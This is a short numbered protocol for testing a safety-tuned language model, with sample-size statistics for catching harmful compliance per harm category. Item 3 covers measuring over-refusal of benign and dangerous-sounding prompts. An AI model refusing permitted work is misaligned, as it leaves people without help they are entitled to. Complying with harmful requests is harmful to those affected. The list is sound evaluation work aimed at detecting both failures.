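1. Count harmful compliance as a share of all answers to unsafe prompts, and count answers that warn first and then help as harmful. With 83 prompts, only a model with no harmful answers at all can show, at 95% confidence, that it stays under 5%. With 400 prompts, it can give up to 12. The judge should not be the model that supplied the training scores, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.
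2. Report the results for each category of harm, and look at the worst one as well as the average. PKU-SafeRLHF uses 14 categories, so 83 prompts leave about six for each. A category in which 30% of answers are harmful would then show none about one time in eight. With 30 prompts per category, the test has a 96% chance of catching a category in which 10% are harmful.
3. Measure refusals on ordinary benign prompts and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and include partial refusals. The helpful model's refusal rate is the right baseline, since it shows what the safety step added.
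4. Train every step with at least three random seeds. The threshold should hold for the worst seed, because the developer will release one model and not an average of three.
5. Build rivals of similar safety. Runs at other penalties, merges at several values of $q$ and a run in the opposite order with matched penalties all qualify. A joint run and a safety-only run are worth adding, because they show whether the two steps achieved anything that one step could not.
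6. Compare the chosen model with each rival directly on the same benign prompts. About 200 prompts are enough to detect a 60% preference four times out of five, and about 800 for a 55% preference. Comparing two separate win rates against the starting model would take roughly 300 and 1,200 prompts to find gaps of the same size, 0.10 and 0.05.
7. Keep the prompts for these final tests separate from those that guided the choice of $\lambda$, $q$ or order. If the model fails and the developer adjusts it, the next round of testing needs new prompts.
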